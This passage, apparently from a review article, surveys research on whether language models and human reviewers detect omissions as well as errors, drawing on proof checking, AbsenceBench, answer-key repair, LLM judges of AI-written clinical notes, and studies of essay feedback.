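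When the position of a gap is known, a program can also check any attempt to fill it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removed parts of 200 correct formal proofs, marked the gaps, and asked models to fill them. An answer earned full credit if the completed proof worked, even if the added text differed from the original.

### Turning Lean's checks into step labels

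Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label ordinary written proofs:

1. A language model writes each step in English and in Lean, without seeing any output from Lean.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order.
3. If a step fails, a second model decides whether the mathematics or only the formal syntax is at fault, and makes one attempt to repair syntax errors.
4. If the mathematics is at fault, the researchers label that step and every later one incorrect.

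The researchers' rule marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, even when that step contains no error. One 19-step proof in their benchmark stops before it reaches the required result, and its last step only introduces the letter S for a sum, a definition that cannot be false. The four commercial models all accepted every step, which is a reasonable judgement of the steps themselves. The benchmark scores only the step labels, so this result doesn't show whether the models noticed that the proof was unfinished.

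In another proof, step 5 relies on an induction that the author never works out in detail. Lean rejected that step. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. Lean's standard may be too strict for written mathematics. Of 30 sampled steps that the pipeline had classed as unjustified assumptions, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 sound without seeing the labels.

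These differences can change which critic scores higher. The researchers trained two copies of the same small model, one on their labels and one on PRM800K's. The model trained on their labels scored higher on four of five benchmarks but lower on ProcessBench (74.9 versus 83.0). They suspect the lower score is mostly because ProcessBench doesn't count a missing justification as an error unless it affects the solution's validity, but they have not tested this explanation.

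### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean cannot tell whether the theorem it checks is the one that someone wanted. The two statements for the even-number problem look like this:

```lean
theorem wanted (n : ℤ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n
theorem proved (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2)
```

If a model writes the second statement and proves it, Lean reports no error and leaves no goal open. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem to find the flaw.

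*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examined mismatches of this kind in collections of Lean problems, including missing hypotheses and incorrect domains. Programs that only inspect the Lean code cannot detect them. Language models given both versions of a problem caught most of the errors but also raised many false alarms, so people still had to check what the models flagged. The models were much better at detecting explicit discrepancies, such as a mismatched definition, than at determining whether the Lean version preserved the intended mathematics.

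## Planted deletions: can language models see what is missing?

In two experiments, researchers deleted parts of sound texts to test whether language models notice omissions. They did not ask the models to tie comments to spans of the flawed text. If the models still do worse on omissions than on other errors, the span format cannot be the only cause.

### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 language models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to list the removed lines. The benchmark has 4,302 items in three domains:

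- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt describes a student who is reciting from memory and may have skipped some lines.
- Sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order.
- Code changes from GitHub. The prompt describes a developer who has edited the change history and wants to know whether any changed lines got lost.

The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines. A short number item could look like this, with the third row showing a variant that marks the gap:

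```text
Original:    40, 47, 54, 61, 68, 75
Edited:      40, 47, 61, 68, 75
Gap marked:  40, 47, <missing line>, 61, 68, 75
```

The correct answer is 54. The task needs no judgement about what belongs in the text, and a simple program that compares the two versions would get everything right.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, reached an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model did better than 40.0%. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%, and the weakest model, Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 14.7%. Reasoning helped only modestly, raising Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, compared with an average of 5,000 for the whole prompt.

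Surprisingly, scores on poems and numbers were lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that many deletions tend to form longer runs, which a model can copy out without interruption. The scoring may also contribute. With h missing lines found, f false alarms and m misses,

F1 = 2h ÷ (2h + f + m).

A model that finds all ten missing lines and wrongly lists three others gets 20 ÷ 23, or 87%. If only one line is missing, and the model finds it but makes the same three false alarms, it gets 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. A critic usually faces the second situation, a long answer with one or two gaps.

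### Inserted lines and marked gaps

The researchers then reversed the task for three of the models. They inserted extra lines into the poems and code changes, about as often as they had deleted lines before, and asked the models to list the additions. In a separate experiment, they deleted lines but put a placeholder in each gap. The table gives F1 scores in percent for all three versions. The placeholder in these results was "missing line" in angle brackets.

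| Model | Poems: deleted | Poems: deleted, gap marked | Poems: inserted | Code: deleted | Code: deleted, gap marked | Code: inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points lower on deleted lines than on inserted ones. But the inserted lines were about Harry Potter characters, and the models had this information in their prompt, so they could spot those lines without comparing the two versions. A deleted line leaves no such clue, except perhaps a broken rhyme or a program that no longer runs. A fairer test would insert lines that fit, such as verses by the same poet. The difference would probably shrink, though it is hard to say by how much.

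The placeholders raised F1 by 35.7% on average. This is a relative gain, averaged over the three models and two kinds of placeholder (the other was a row of underscores). The version in the table did better, and lifted Claude's average over all three domains from 66.9% to 83.3%. (Two of the models have identical code scores with both placeholders, which could be a copying error in the paper.)

### The attention hypothesis

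Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer, the standard design for language models, combines information from different parts of a text. At each position, the model computes a query, which it compares with a key for every position it can draw on. In simplified form, the weight that a query q gives to position j is

weight_j = exp(q · k_j) ÷ Σ_i exp(q · k_i),

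where k_j is the key at position j. A deleted line has no position in the edited text, so it has no key there, and no query can give it any weight. A placeholder creates a position with a key of its own.

The prompt also includes the original version, so the deleted line still has keys there and the model can access its text. The model has to detect that a line in the original has no counterpart in the copy. The attention formula makes this awkward because the weights always add up to 1. Even when there is no counterpart, the weight must go somewhere, often to similar lines, and the model has to distinguish this from a real match.

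The placeholder result fits the hypothesis but is weaker support than it first appears. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also reveals where each gap is and how many there are. Instead of comparing every line, the model can look up what stood between 47 and 61 in the original. People would presumably improve with placeholders too, so improvement alone doesn't show that the difficulty comes from how Transformer attention works. A better test would add decoy placeholders where nothing is missing, so that the marks alone wouldn't reveal the gaps. The paper also doesn't measure what the models attend to.

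Even with the gaps marked, all three models did worse on deleted lines than on inserted ones. So the lack of a position to attend to is probably part of the problem, as the researchers conclude, but not all of it.

### A newer model, with mixed results

The models tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are old, and the leaderboard on the benchmark's website still has Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place. A more recent run comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard file format for describing benchmarks and tests it by having AI agents rebuild existing ones. That run used Claude Sonnet 4, also a 2025 model, so it doesn't show how well 2026 models would do.

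Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, without placeholders. If it is a Transformer like its predecessors, which seems very likely, attention does not prevent a model from finding deletions in poems and number sequences. The improvement may not all come from the model, though. On the first attempt, the combined F1 was 59% with one prompt and 71% with another. These scores rose to 92% and 96%, respectively, after the researchers split the items into batches and checked that every item had an answer.

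Code changes remained difficult, with an F1 of 23% or 45% depending on the prompt. The breakdown is more interesting than the scores:

| Prompt | Missing lines found | Listed lines that were really missing | Lines listed per item | Lines missing per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt about omissions | 92.6% | 13.4% | 26.1 | 3.8 |
| Original AbsenceBench prompt | 99.9% | 28.8% | 13.1 | 3.8 |

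The model found nearly all the missing lines but also flagged many that weren't missing. With the better prompt, a developer would have to check about three and a half lines for each real omission, and with the other, about seven. Flagging too many lines is a different failure from overlooking omissions, but either can produce a low F1.

AbsenceBench is also easier than real criticism in one way, because the model receives the complete original, while a critic of a chat model's answer has no complete version to compare it with. Fu and colleagues therefore warn that a model could solve the benchmark and still fail to notice a missing reasoning step or piece of evidence.

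### Wrong and missing entries in answer keys

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted both omissions and wrong entries in answer keys, which makes the two easier to compare. Each key listed the words that can express a given meaning, with the correct words taken from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms. The researchers prepared three versions of each of 240 keys: one unchanged, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words deleted. They asked a model to repair the key by naming words to REMOVE or ADD.

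Suppose the meaning is "money paid regularly for work" and the key is

> pay, wage, salary, rent

Here "rent" is wrong and "remuneration" is missing. A good reviewer would write REMOVE: rent and ADD: remuneration.

The reviewers were three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words found | Planted omissions found | Words removed per sound key | Words added per sound key |
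|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 72B | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The two smaller models found wrong words six to seven times as often as omissions. They also added about one word to each sound key, which needed none, so they did not miss omissions simply because they never added words. The largest model found more omissions, but it added an average of 5.5 words to each sound key. Some of these may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so 5.5 is an upper limit on its wrong additions per sound key.

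The rates for wrong words also overstate the reviewers' ability. A sound key contains three to eight words, and the 7B model removed about two of them. A reviewer that deletes this freely will remove many wrong words by chance. Adding words freely is much less likely to restore the missing ones, because only two are missing and there are thousands to choose from.

### Why a missing entry is harder to challenge

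A reviewer can check "rent" by asking whether it means money paid for work. To check "remuneration", the reviewer first has to think of the word, which whoever wrote the key failed to do.

Chen and colleagues make the argument precise by imagining a reviewer who can always tell whether a given word belongs. Checking the four words in the key would expose "rent". But the full set of correct answers might be

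- S₁ = {pay, wage, salary}, or
- S₂ = {pay, wage, salary, remuneration}.

The reviewer would get the same four answers in both cases, so checking the existing entries cannot show that the key is complete. A reviewer may still happen to think of "remuneration", and many reviewers suggest new words. But they cannot be certain that the key is complete unless they know how many words there should be or can check every possible candidate.

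The researchers also ran a version that gave the reviewer a list of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that should contain every word on the list that follows the rule. The reviewer only had to go through the list, without having to come up with candidates itself. This version also used a stronger model as the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| | Wrong entries | Missing entries |
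|---|---|---|
| Found when planted | 94% | 64% |
| Same kind of edit made to a sound key | 64% | 54% |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.40) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.20) |

The gap in the first row is much narrower than the gaps for the smaller models. But GPT-5.1 also made unnecessary changes to more than half of the sound keys. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues could no longer distinguish its detection rate for omissions from zero, while its rate for wrong entries was clearly above zero.

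This correction is probably too harsh. It subtracts every key to which the reviewer made an unnecessary addition, although most such additions would not have hit the missing word by chance. On the synonym keys, GPT-5.1 found 57% of the omissions but has a corrected score of −0.27, which can't mean that it would have done better by guessing. The ordering is the same with or without the correction, and the ordering matters more here than the exact size of the gap.

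The gap remained when all the candidates were visible, so having to think of the missing entry cannot fully explain it. Part of the explanation may be that the main experiments switched off step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 reason while writing such a key from scratch, its F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98, presumably because it could test the words one at a time. A reviewer that reasoned this way might also find most of the omissions.

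### Review can make omissions more common

If reviewers mostly remove entries, each round of review makes a key more accurate but no more complete. Chen and colleagues model this by assuming that reviewers remove only wrong entries, which leaves the omissions unchanged. But their results suggest that review can make a key less complete, since the 14B reviewer removed 1.8 correct words from the average sound key, and each removal created a new omission.

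The researchers saw a similar pattern in a system that generates school test questions and has a model review each answer key. An automatic grader counted 316 omissions and 33 wrong entries in the keys. Wrong entries became less common from one round of review to the next, while omissions became more common. These counts are rough, because the grader repeated its verdict on a failed question only 25% of the time, but their direction matches the controlled experiment's.

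### Something to point at

Both experiments gave the models a way to report omissions. An AbsenceBench answer consists of lines copied from the original, much like a list of source-side marks. The answer-key reviewers had a separate ADD line, similar to the omission field in WMT's 2026 translation task. The models still did worse on omissions than on inserted lines in AbsenceBench and wrong entries in the answer-key experiment. Removing the requirement to mark a span would therefore not be enough to make critics good at finding omissions. That requirement could still make them worse at it, but neither experiment measured this effect because neither had a group restricted to spans.

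The placeholder result suggests that a mark can help a critic find a gap if it is there before the critic starts reading. The empty tags used for translations can't do this, because the critic inserts them only after noticing that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in tests on medical notes. It points out that a real evaluator cannot use AbsenceBench's placeholders, since anyone able to place them correctly would already have found the omissions.

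Naming the possible omission is a more practical alternative. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on patches, small changes to a program that fix a reported problem. The researchers deleted one branch from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. The reviewing model had to accept the patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", but did not have to mark anything. GPT-4.1 rejected 53% of the damaged patches, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rejected 7%. When the researchers added a note naming the missing piece, both models rejected all of them. An empty section with the same heading did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the note's content.

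That note was always correct, because the researchers knew what they had deleted. On real patches, a program had to guess what might be missing, and Guo and colleagues found that its guesses caused many false alarms. With these guesses, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches in their development set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. A plausible guess gives the reviewer something to point to even when nothing is missing.

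One of the real patches shows how hard such a suggestion can be to check by reading. The task was to make part of Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false. The patch tested whether the value was in the pair (True, False), which looks right but still accepts the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. Running the code with 1 as input reveals the omission immediately.

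The researchers therefore had a model write a test for each patch, and kept only the tests that failed on the unpatched program. If the patched program still failed its test, the patch was defective 82% of the time. If it passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time, because a test, like a rubric, misses whatever its author did not think of.

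## AI-written clinical notes: finding omissions by checking facts one at a time

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to correct before signing. About 30% of physician practices were using them by September 2025, according to Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*. As in translation, a critic can check the text against a source, here the transcript. But a good note leaves out much of the conversation, so the critic also has to decide which missing facts matter.

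Omissions are the most common error in AI-written clinical notes. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on readings of 11 scripts based on real appointments. Medical residents found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions, such as not saying which ear a finding was in, made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors across three published audits. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products and also found that omissions were the most common error.

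These figures are shares of errors, and the share of notes with an omission is much lower. Medical Economics (2026) reports that in a pilot with 31 physicians, 18% of 356 reviewed notes had an omission and 94.7% had no significant error of any kind.

Checking every note by hand would cancel much of the time saved by having AI write them, so companies use language models as judges. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether such judges can find omissions when given both the transcript and the note. None of the judges had to attach its criticism to a span of the note.

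### Building notes with a known gap

The researchers started with mock consultations: recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, simulated US appointments, and scenarios they had written themselves. The UK and US collections came with notes by clinicians, but these had too many gaps to be good answer keys, like the reference annotations in translation. A model auditor found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 usable notes, and an average of 7 to 11 per note. This doesn't mean that the clinicians wrote bad notes, because the auditor was strict and the UK notes are brief by design.

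The researchers therefore built their own notes from the transcripts:

1. A language model listed the facts in the transcript, with a supporting quotation for each, without seeing any note. Three further model checks looked for unsupported, trivial or missing facts.
2. A model used this list to repair the clinician's note. The result is the clean note.
3. A model located every place where the clean note states each fact.
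4. The researchers removed one fact, either everywhere or only at its main location.
5. Models from two different families checked that the edit had worked, that no other fact had disappeared, and that the note still read naturally.

An invented note shows the difference between the two kinds of removal:

```text
History:   Two days of redness on the left shin. No fever.
Allergies: Clindamycin.
Plan:      Flucloxacillin for 7 days. Avoid clindamycin (allergy).
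```

Removing the allergy completely means deleting it from both "Allergies" and "Plan". Deleting it only from "Allergies" leaves what the researchers call a restatement trace. In other cases, only part of the fact remains, such as a symptom without its duration.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks. The most common reasons for failure were leftover mentions of the fact and notes that no longer read naturally.

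The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a flawed version and a clean one. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in 202 it contains something added or altered. All the added or altered content and 113 of the omissions came from an earlier version of the benchmark, built by a different procedure. Mixing the two procedures could have exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of error, but leaving out the older omissions slightly widened that difference for the best design.

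### Two ways to score a judge

The first measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin. A tie counts as half:

discrimination = (W + 0.5 × T) ÷ N,

where N is the number of pairs, W the number in which the flawed note scores lower, and T the number of ties. Guessing gives 0.5. One judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and tied in 63%, so its discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585. In nearly two thirds of the pairs, removing a fact had not changed the score at all.

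A hospital never has a clean copy of the same note for comparison, so the second measure has the judge assess one note at a time. It compares how often the judge flags notes with an omission (the detection rate) with how often it flags clean notes (the false-alarm rate). The researchers call detection usable only if the false-alarm rate is 10% or less and the detection rate clearly exceeds it.

### Eight simple judges

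The researchers made eight judge designs by combining three choices. The judge either checks only that the transcript supports the note or also checks that nothing important is missing. It gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The software either asks it once or asks it eight times and combines the answers. All eight designs used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination: added or altered | Discrimination: omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
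|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
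| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design scored well on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poorly on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The support-only judges' low scores on omissions are unsurprising, since they were not instructed to look for them. The completeness judges were, but scored only slightly better. None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. The two yes/no completeness judges flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also almost a third of the clean ones.

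### Remedies that did not work

The table covers three possible remedies: asking about completeness, using a score, and asking eight times. Each raised discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average, and all three together raised it from 0.500 to 0.634.

The researchers also tested different wordings of a prompt from their own commercial product. The original prompt told the judge that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1%. This was the only rewording that increased detection without increasing false alarms, though the false-alarm rate was still above the researchers' limit.

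Finally, they tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. In the main trial, the best rewrite improved discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but reduced it by 2.3 points on 47 new ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

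One prompt from an earlier GEPA trial told the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It also seemed to fail, but the judge had reasoning switched off and at most 1,024 tokens for its answer, so it had little room to follow the instruction. When the researchers later allowed reasoning, the same prompt's score rose from 0.546 to 0.669. They call this version the evolved prompt.

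### Listing the facts and checking each one

The researchers also built the procedure into a series of separate model calls, which they call the pipeline:

1. One model lists the clinically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A third model receives the note and the list, without the grades, and runs a presence check on each fact. It answers that the fact is fully present, partly present or absent.
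4. For each fact judged absent, another call looks again. It can overturn the verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact, and a program confirms that the quotation is real.
5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

Unlike a rubric written beforehand for a question, the list is specific to one consultation. The fourth step also makes good use of quotation, because a model that says a fact is present can be made to prove it. (In practice this step overturned about a quarter of the absences and made no measurable difference to which notes the pipeline flagged.)

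For the shin infection, the checks might look like this. The grades are invented.

| Fact in the transcript | Grade | Allergy removed everywhere | Allergy removed only under "Allergies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness on the left shin for two days | Supporting | Present | Present |
| No fever | Critical | Present | Present |
| Allergic to clindamycin | Critical | **Absent** | Present |
| Flucloxacillin for 7 days | Critical | Present | Present |
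| Result | | Flag | No flag |

The last step matters because averaging the answers would hide most omissions. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers the average by less than three points. Clean notes averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. On one set of notes, a cut-off on the average detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same answers.

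A looser rule that also flagged missing supporting facts would have caught 59.0% of the omissions in the full benchmark, but would also have flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. Good notes often leave such facts out, so the grading matters as much as the checks.

### Is it the list or the questions?

To test the list on its own, the researchers gave it to an ordinary judge that still returned one overall score. Discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A version of the pipeline that answered yes or no for each fact on the same kind of list reached 0.786. So the list accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from requiring an answer for every item, which keeps the judge from skipping any.

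Reasoning didn't replace the separate questions. An ordinary judge with both the list and a large reasoning budget reached 0.699.

The evidence for the evolved prompt is weaker. With the same reasoning budget, the plain completeness prompt reached 0.670 and the evolved prompt 0.669, so the instruction to list facts added nothing measurable to discrimination. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* nevertheless treats the evolved prompt as a second, independent sign that listing facts is what works. The instruction may have helped make "flag anything below 10" a workable rule, because the evolved prompt gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10. The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt with reasoning would do the same.

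### What to expect from 1,000 notes

On the full benchmark, the pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The evolved prompt detected 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. For omissions graded critical, the detection rates were 39.7% for the pipeline and 58.9% for the evolved prompt.

The practical meaning of these rates depends on how common omissions are. In the same researchers' companion study of three commercial scribes, a strict panel of models confirmed an omission in 87 of 565 notes, or about 15%. The table applies that share to 1,000 notes, giving 150 with an omission and 850 that are assumed to have no flaws. The last three rows use detection and false-alarm rates that the researchers measured on 261 of the real notes.

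| Method | Omissions found | Omissions missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark rates | 37 | 113 | 23 | 62% |
| Evolved prompt, benchmark rates | 55 | 95 | 53 | 51% |
| Pipeline, real notes | 78 | 72 | 190 | 29% |
| Evolved prompt, real notes | 128 | 22 | 376 | 25% |
| Evolved prompt, real notes, flagging below 8 | 48 | 102 | 44 | 52% |

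At the benchmark rates, the evolved prompt finds 18 more omissions than the pipeline and raises 30 more false alarms. Both methods miss most omissions.

Both methods flag far more on real notes, because a real note usually lacks several facts from the transcript, while each benchmark note lacks only one. Some of the flags counted as false alarms are probably real omissions that the panel did not confirm. Lowering the evolved prompt's threshold makes the false alarms manageable again, but the researchers chose and tested the new threshold on the same notes. A hospital would have to set its own threshold, using notes that someone had already checked.

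The methods also differ in what they give the doctor. The pipeline identifies the missing fact and quotes the transcript, which amounts to a source-side mark. When it flagged a real note with a confirmed omission, it identified that omission about three-quarters of the time, based on a rough comparison of wording. The researchers describe the evolved prompt's flag as a bare score. The published prompt also includes an instruction for the judge to list what is missing, but the researchers report results only for the score.

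Checking 1,000 notes costs about $450 with the pipeline and $46 with the evolved prompt. But the evolved prompt's benchmark results come from a majority vote over three runs, which would presumably cost closer to $138. Single runs detect slightly more than the majority vote, 38.6% to 41.0%, with false alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%.

### Facts that appear twice

Neither method reliably detects an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the evolved prompt flagged four, which is about the rate at which it flags clean notes.

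The shin example shows why. If the allergy is missing under "Allergies" but the plan mentions it, the correct answer to "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is yes. Under the instructions for the simpler version of the pipeline, a fact in an unexpected section counts as present, and the evolved prompt tells the judge not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once.

This makes it debatable whether the judges are failing. The researchers argue that they are, because 55 of the 61 surviving restatements in the whole benchmark were under a different heading from the deleted statement. A doctor who looks only at the allergy list before prescribing would miss an allergy recorded only in the plan. But 37 of the 61 were in the assessment or plan, where someone reading the whole note would find them. The flaw is closer to misplaced information than missing information. A more specific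 presence check, such as "Does the *allergy section* list clindamycin?", might catch it. The researchers suggest scoring each section separately but have not tried it.

### A judge that is better at omissions

One judge did better on omissions than on added or altered content, the opposite of the eight simple designs. The researchers made it deliberately simple and modeled it on a method in RAGAS, an open-source library for evaluating AI answers. The method lists facts from a source and measures how many the answer covers. The judge's coverage score reached 0.817 on omissions and 0.665 on added or altered content.

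Coverage does not detect invented facts, because adding a fact removes none of the listed ones. If a note wrongly adds that the patient has diabetes, all four facts in the shin example are still present and coverage stays at 100%. The pipeline has the same weakness. It scored 0.795 on omissions and 0.661 on added or altered content, so a hospital using it would need a second judge to look for false statements. The evolved prompt checks for both kinds of error and scored 0.978 on added or altered content.

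The RAGAS-style judge was useless with its original rule, which flagged any note that missed a fact on the list. The list had about 62 facts, many of which no doctor would write down, and the judge flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. With an adjusted threshold, it detected 20.9% of omissions with a 10.0% false-alarm rate. Still, its coverage score used the same model as the eight simple judges, also run without reasoning, so the model could find many of the omissions once it had a specific fact to look for.

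### How far to trust the results

The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They have published the benchmark, prompts and judgements, but not the text of the commercial scribes' notes. The pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed about ten notes. Sebastian Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, reviewed these without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. No outside clinician has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

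The pipeline also resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, since both start with a model listing facts from the transcript, and this could favour the pipeline. The RAGAS-style judge used different prompts and did about as well on omissions, but it lists facts too, so its result only partly addresses the objection. The pipeline also named confirmed omissions in real notes, which is better evidence because nobody had planted them.

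With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the plain completeness judge, which gives a single score, detected 19.9% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With GPT-5.4, it detected 4.7% with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. Gemini was still much better on added or altered content (0.961) than on omissions (0.683). On one set of notes, the pipeline's advantage over the plain judge shrank, with the pipeline detecting 22.1% of omissions and the judge 16.5%, both at 2.1% false alarms. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off completely, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement. Newer models have since replaced both, and a simple prompt may now do most of what the pipeline did for GPT-5.4.

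### Physicians miss both kinds of error

Omissions are probably harder for people to find too. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor has to remember a missing detail, possibly after seeing several other patients, but only has to recognise a wrong one on the page. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on these tools, makes the same point.

The one direct comparison does not show this difference. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, according to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed,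 on average, two thirds of the drafts with errors.

So the models' large gap between omissions and other errors may not be inevitable in reviewing. But the physicians' equally low rates could also mean that they read the drafts too quickly to catch much of either kind. A difference might appear if they read more carefully. Having the source may also help. The physicians reviewing messages did not have it, while clinicians in another study had it and found 50.4% of omissions, but the tasks differed too much to credit the source alone.

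Either way, a physician's signature is weak protection against the omissions that a model judge misses. If a flag named the missing fact, the physician would not have to remember it, but none of these studies tested whether physicians correct more notes when they get such a flag.

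## Essay feedback: sentence comments and overall comments

Writing teachers usually write short comments in the margins about particular sentences and a longer comment at the end about the whole essay. The end comment works like an answer-level label written out in prose, so teachers can use it to describe flaws that have no span, such as a missing argument or a muddled plan. It is less clear whether writing in the margins draws teachers' attention away from such flaws, and few studies have varied the format to find out.

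### Local and overall concerns

In *Responding to Student Writing*, Sommers (1982) examined how 35 teachers at two American universities commented on drafts. The comments gave students little idea of which problems mattered most, and a remark about spelling seemed as important as one about logic. One teacher told a student, in a single sentence, to check the punctuation and "think more about what you are thinking about." Comments on a paragraph about the Super Bowl corrected individual sentences and also told the student to develop the paragraph, although developing it properly would probably mean deleting some of the corrected sentences. A University of Michigan teaching guide warns instructors about the same contradiction.

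One of the essays effectively contained a dispersed error. The student argued that the United States must use nuclear power because it has nothing better, and also that nuclear power is quite safe and should be the main source of energy. Each argument casts doubt on the other, but neither is a mistake by itself. The teacher's comments on the opening paragraph were so general that they could have applied to almost any essay.

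Sommers argues that useful advice has to be anchored in the details of the student's text. An end comment can do this too, for example by naming two arguments in the text and explaining how they conflict. A marginal note that says only "be specific" does not, even though it marks an exact place in the text.

The essay doesn't count comments by type or compare formats, so it is better evidence of the problem than of its cause. Sommers later said that the essay lacked "real" students, and Rutz agrees in *Recovering the Conversation*. The research did include interviews with some students.

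*Teachers' Rhetorical Comments on Student Papers* (Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford, 1993) was a much larger study, covering 300 teachers and 3,000 papers, according to a 2014 blog summary of the same title. It focused on "global comments", which are general evaluative comments at the beginning or end of a paper. This definition depends partly on a comment's position, so it can't be used to test whether position affects what teachers say.

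Placement, scope and importance are separate properties of a comment, although discussions of feedback often confuse them. A comment beside the thesis sentence can address a failure of the whole argument, and an end comment can list typing errors. The usual terms for importance are higher-order concerns, such as argument and organisation, and lower-order concerns, such as grammar and style.

### Changing only the interface

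*Effects of Interfaces for Annotation on Communication in a Collaborative Task* (Wojahn, Neuwirth and Bullock, 1998) compared three ways of commenting on a text. Two placed comments in or beside the text, and the third used a split screen. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Shape It* (Hallman Martini, 2019) gives the fullest summary of the results and treats the split screen as equivalent to an end comment.

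People who commented in the text wrote more comments and reported significantly more lower-order problems, but the number of higher-order problems did not differ significantly. So the in-text format seems to have added comments about lower-order problems without replacing those about higher-order ones.

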